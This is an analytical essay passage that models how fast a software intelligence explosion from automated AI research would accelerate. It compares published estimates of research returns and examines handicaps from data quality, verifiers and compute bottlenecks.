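Forethought accepts that good data will be harder to make once AI surpasses human level, and that AI systems will at first struggle with techniques they have just invented. It still expects a software intelligence explosion to accelerate, because it thinks these difficulties will be about equally large at every stage. A simple model shows when this argument holds.

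### A simple model of the feedback loop

Let S be the level of software, measured by how far it has cut the compute needed for a given capability. Let E be all the research effort so far. The model has two parts:

S = E^r

effort added per month = k × S

In the first equation, each doubling of total effort multiplies S by 2^r, so r measures the returns to research effort. The second equation holds if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort builds up twice as fast. The constant k sets the starting pace.

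To double S, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to supply it. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long, so progress continues but keeps slowing down. If the first doubling takes 4 months and r is 1.5, software improves about a thousandfold (ten doublings) in 17 months, and the next doubling takes 12 days. The same thousandfold improvement takes 40 months if r is 1, and almost 18 years if r is 0.7.

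Taken literally, the model with r at 1.5 fits infinitely many doublings into about 19 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this is possible only if the time each pass through the feedback loop takes shrinks towards zero. If that time stays fixed, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite at any particular date. Reflection's reinforcement-learning run took four weeks, and in the example the eighth doubling would take less time than that. A lab could get several doublings from one run, but it would still have to wait for the run to finish.

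The model also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work. Published versions, which follow the economist Charles Jones, allow for duplicated effort:

rate of improvement in S = δ × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

R is the research effort at a given time, and δ is a constant. A λ below 1 means researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and a higher β means finding new ideas gets harder more quickly. In these models, r is λ/β, and progress still accelerates if r is above 1. The simple model is the case where λ is 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is again 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, compared with 0.79 in the simple model.

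The model also assumes that more AI researchers are equivalent to better ones, and this assumption matters more for data. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. But a million copies of a model that can't tell useful training tasks from useless ones may just produce many useless tasks.

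AI doesn't do all the research yet, either. Forethought starts its account of the explosion at "AI-human parity", when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its people. It guesses that the two together might then do ten times as much thinking as the people alone, making software progress about three times as fast and overall AI progress about twice as fast. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace had already roughly doubled by October 2026 while people there still directed the research, so a doubled pace doesn't show that a company has reached parity.

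### Published estimates of r

If software and research effort have both grown steadily for some time, researchers estimate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of software by that of research effort. Tadepalli's central estimates are that AI efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07.

Tadepalli compares this with earlier results. Two come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and another comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden. Daniel Eth and Davidson give only a range, from 1 to 4. Ege Erdil and others studied chess programs.

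| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and others | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range in the table excludes values below 1. The inputs to these estimates are also poor. For language models, Ho and Whitfill used the number of natural language processing papers published as a proxy for research effort. That count leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which owe a lot to computer vision research. They also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate. When they measured effort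 by OpenAI's staff and compute instead, the growth rates they used imply an r of about 0.96.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if r is between 1.2 and 1.9, fully automating AI R&D would make AI progress ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The calculation assumes that r stays in this range and that nothing else slows progress, but they name a shortage of data as one of the things that might.

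In Tadepalli's own model, AI systems must become more efficient at the research tasks they can already do, and the share of research tasks they can do must also grow fast enough. This second condition has its own version of r, estimated at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an explosion.

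The two conditions correspond roughly to data quality and data coverage, though Tadepalli doesn't discuss them in those terms. Better examples of a familiar skill mostly raise efficiency, as Tadepalli defines it, because doing a task better counts the same as doing it more cheaply. Examples of a new skill extend the range of tasks. On the central estimates, losing only 7% of the returns in the first condition would be enough to stop an explosion, while a shortage of coverage would have to remove about 70% of the returns in the second. If that is right, an explosion could happen even if coverage improved quite slowly, but a small decline in the gains from better data for skills that models already have could prevent it.

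### Constant and growing handicaps

Forethought illustrates its main claim with two versions of an intelligence explosion. In the first, AI takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. In the second, a shortage of good data lengthens both steps by 50%, to 6 months and 1.5 months. The whole process takes 7.5 months instead of 5, but the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first.

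The simple model supports this. If every doubling takes 50% longer, the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's doesn't change. With r at 1.5, each doubling still takes 0.79 times as long as the one before, and ten doublings take 26 months instead of 17.

But the handicap may begin partway through, when AI passes the level of the best human data. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months as before and the handicap applies from the second one on. The doublings then take 4, 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months. For a while, an observer might conclude that the explosion was coming to an end, although its long-run course hadn't changed.

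The conclusion changes if the handicap keeps growing, so that data work gets harder with every doubling of S, on top of the usual difficulty of finding new ideas. The time each doubling takes is then the time the last one took, multiplied by 0.79 and by the factor by which the handicap grew. If the handicap grows by 26% per doubling, the two factors cancel out and progress stops accelerating. The table assumes that r is 1.5 and that the first doubling takes 4 months.

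| Growth in the handicap per doubling | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 17 months |
| 10% | 0.87 | 23 months |
| 20% | 0.95 | 32 months |
| 26% | 1.00 | 40 months |
| 40% | 1.11 | 67 months |

The limit of 26% depends on r. It is 39% at Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 12% if r is 1.2, and about 5% at Tadepalli's 1.07. Duplicated effort also lowers the limit, to 15% with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) states the general condition in terms borrowed from epidemics. A gain in AI research ability has to produce enough further research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of progress, just as an epidemic grows only if each case causes more than one new case.

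Forethought argues that the handicap is constant because no step above human level can draw on a stock of better human data, which makes each step harder by about the same amount. This explains why the handicap exists at every step, but not why its size would stay the same. A lab without human experts has to rely on its own verifiers, so whether the handicap grows depends on whether those verifiers improve as fast as the models they check.

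In mathematics, Lean checks a superhuman proof as reliably as a student's, so it doesn't need to improve as models do, but a model acting as a judge does. Song and colleagues found that stronger judges helped more, but that any given judge helped less when the answers came from a stronger model. This shortfall stays constant if each new model judges its own generation's work as well as its predecessor judged its own, and grows if judging falls a little further behind each time. In that case, I. J. Good's runaway cycle of self-improvement could work for proofs and code but fail for research taste.

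The experiments in which models set their own problems don't settle the question. Several runs stopped improving, which might suggest that further improvement quickly gets harder. But those runs used small models and fixed methods, whereas an explosion would include research into better methods. Learning new techniques may even get easier with time. Han and colleagues' larger models needed much less generated text than smaller ones to learn the contents of a collection. If this trend continues, each new technique will take less generated text to teach than the last.

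Forethought also describes a case in which acceleration gets stronger once AI passes human level. Improving data may get steadily harder as the data approaches the level of the best human work, then stop getting harder once AI systems make all their own data. Past measurements of software progress would include that growing difficulty, so the r estimated from them would be too low for the later period. Forethought finds this case less likely, because copying existing skill and creating new skill seem to be different kinds of work. Overall, it would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

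A lab could measure the handicap by recording how much compute and human work it spends on data for each doubling of software efficiency. In the simple model with r at 1.5, this effort should grow by 59% from one doubling to the next even without a handicap. If it grew by more than 100% per doubling over several doublings, the extra AI researchers would not be keeping up with the work required.

### If the gains from data run out

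Increasing difficulty slows the gains from data, and the gains might also stop altogether. They must eventually stop if the only method is to choose better pages from a fixed collection of web text.

Better text supplied about 66% of the combined gain from text and recipes, measured on a logarithmic scale, according to the grid study's yearly figures. Suppose the same share applied to all software progress and r were 1.5. If the gains from data stopped while research effort kept growing, r would fall to about 0.5, and each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before. If half of the gains from data stopped, r would be about 1, and progress would be steady.

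Moving the data researchers to work on recipes would give a one-off boost by multiplying the effort spent on recipes. It wouldn't restore the old r, because each later doubling of that effort would still produce the same small gain.

This is only an illustration. The grid study used small models and public web text, so its 66% is weak evidence about the data that leading labs use now. It also measured the kind of gain most likely to run out. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, but labs have been moving to generated problems and reinforcement-learning environments, which don't come from a fixed stock.

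Computer vision offers some evidence that better recipes alone might be enough. The two estimates of r for that field are 1.2 and 1.26, even though its training photographs hardly changed for years. If recipes for language models had similar returns, losing every gain from data wouldn't stop an explosion. But both estimates have ranges that extend well below 1, and image recognition had many easy improvements to find.

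Gains from data may also wear out, if Greenblatt is right that they carry over to much later models less well than other advances do. An environment that challenges one model may be trivial for its successor, and the method used to build it may not work for harder tasks. If a lab loses a fifth of its gains this way, it needs 1.25 doublings' worth of discoveries for each doubling it keeps, so an r of 1.5 falls to 1.2. If it loses a third, r falls from 1.5 to 1.

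Some of the loss would be easier to repair. If the old method still works, the lab can rerun it with a stronger model and doesn't need a new discovery. The agents that now build coding environments by the hundred thousand might be reusable this way. Greenblatt's concern applies more to data for skills where each new level of ability needs a different kind of task.

### What compute limits mean for data

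Compute barely grows in a software intelligence explosion, so any improvement that depends on more compute weakens the argument for one. How much it does so depends on two corrections to r, one upward and one downward.

Some estimates of r assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, but Ho's best guess is 10-fold. Since r depends on logarithms of growth rates, using Ho's rate multiplies it by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, so an r of 1.5 would become 3.1. However, Ho isn't sure that progress was this fast before the recent growth in post-training, so the higher rate may not hold for the whole period.

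The second correction lowers r. If much past progress came from methods that work better at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, then growing training runs account for part of that progress. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r from 3.1 back to about 1.6. Forethought accepts that this could "very plausibly" block an explosion, but treats the problem as a shortage of compute rather than of data.

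Researchers also need compute for experiments. One common formula calculates research effort by multiplying experimental compute to the power 2/3 by researchers' work to the power 1/3. Doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed compute therefore raises research effort by 26%. Ho and Whitfill estimate these exponents from OpenAI's spending. With them, r/3 must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate itself, and none of their estimates of r is high enough. Their estimate of 1.89 for language models gives 0.63.

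Another formula puts a hard limit on the speed-up:

research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute for experiments and L is the work of researchers, both set to 1 at the start. A negative ρ means that neither can fully replace the other. If ρ is −0.2 and L becomes infinite, research effort rises to 2^5, or 32 times its starting level. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses a limit of about 30 times from this formula, but concludes that the compute-bottleneck objection is unconvincing. Even under that limit, progress could accelerate until a year's worth at the old pace took about 12 days.

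There is little evidence on which formula is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that researchers' work could readily replace compute in their basic model, but that it could not when they assumed that useful experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs. The answer depends on how well small experiments predict what happens at full scale.

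Ho suggests that these limits may matter less for progress driven by data. Whether that is right depends on how much compute data work needs. Forethought points out that researchers can use the same data in each experiment, so running more experiments doesn't require more data. But a lab needs compute to generate new data, check it, and find out whether it improves a model.

Generating data seems to be the cheapest part, at least for familiar work such as rewriting web pages or adding bugs to code. Having models think for a long time to produce demonstrations better than any human's would cost much more.

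Once AI systems can create tasks cheaply, the main expense is having a model practise on them. Suppose an expert charges $1,000 to create a task and the model's attempts at it cost $500, which is within the range Greenblatt guessed for a hard software task. If an AI system can create an equally good task for $10, the total falls from $1,500 to $510, and the same budget pays for almost three times as many tasks. Making task creation free would then save only another 2%. To save more than that, the lab would have to make the attempts cheaper.

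Better software does that too, since an explosion makes models cheaper to run. But harder tasks take longer. If models moved from attempts of about 12 minutes, the median in Reflection's run, to projects that take a full day, each attempt would last 120 times as long, and models would have to become 120 times as efficient to bring the cost of an attempt back to its old level. The handicap could therefore grow even if AI systems became excellent at inventing tasks. Forethought mentions a partial remedy, which is to reward a model for each good step instead of only for the final result. The model would then learn more from each attempt, but a lab could make this change only once.

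Some tasks take far more compute to check than others. A proof checker or a set of software tests uses very little compared with generating the attempts, but checking an attempt at an AI research task may require a training run that costs thousands of dollars. Producing data that teaches models to do AI research is therefore limited by the same shortage of compute as the research itself. This makes Ho's suggestion weaker for AI research, the skill that an intelligence explosion needs most.

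The last limit is the compute needed to find out what works at full scale. Greenblatt expects automated researchers to compare texts, and small training runs are good enough for many of these comparisons, but they favour filters that are too strict for large runs. So compute still limits data work, though probably less than it limits the search for new architectures.

### Where the researchers disagree

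Forethought and Ho differ less about data than about compute. Ho leans towards thinking that automating AI research would not make progress accelerate wildly, because he expects compute limits to be strong. He could be right about that even if Forethought is right that data problems won't stop an explosion. After studying software progress, Ho thought an explosion less likely than before, but he would still give about a 15% chance to an extreme version, in which software improves 100,000-fold in a year.

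Ho and Whitfill write that if most software progress turned out to come from better data, people should perhaps think an explosion less likely. They add in a footnote that an explosion would still be conceivable, because AI systems could improve data themselves by checking and filtering it, writing more varied problems and helping to build environments. AI systems now do most of these things for code and mathematics, which supports the footnote in those fields. Their main claim still looks right for work that has no exact check.

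Greenblatt agrees with Forethought that the loop could accelerate. He wrote in 2025 that AI systems generating their own training environments could make progress faster than exponential, as automated AI research in general could. But he didn't expect this to affect overall progress much, and he thought any effect would build up gradually, because he had seen little evidence of it in the previous year. He also said that gains from data may not carry over to much later models, a possibility that Forethought's argument doesn't include. This matters most if r is close to 1, because losing even a tenth of the gains could then determine whether progress accelerates.

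Millidge doubts that paying experts to demonstrate one skill after another will lead to a sudden explosion. Human work is then an input that doesn't grow with S, so a better AI system doesn't speed up the next step very much. Forethought expects AI systems to escape this limit by first automating AI research, where they can study their own failures and build whatever data they lack. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish AI research, where AI agents can quickly test changes to AI systems and see which ones help, from fields such as biology, where advances may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

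A reply to Millidge describes a third possibility. Labs might build a huge system that finds skills models lack and creates data to teach them. This system could automate most jobs within a decade or so without any change in how models learn, and it would gradually automate itself too. Progress could then transform the economy even with r below 1, though more slowly than in an explosion.

The reader who raised the problem of keeping research taste up to date also makes a more direct objection in reply to Forethought's essay. This reader thinks there is a good chance that it will be difficult or impossible to accelerate progress without more compute until AI systems learn from about as few examples as people do. Forethought expects the explosion to begin while AI still needs many more examples than people do, with large numbers of fast copies making up for this, and to produce an efficient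 learning method along the way. If the reader is right, that method has to come first, and people would have to do much of the work of finding it. The reader accepts that learning efficiency might jump at about that stage, but isn't sure the jump would start a process that keeps accelerating.
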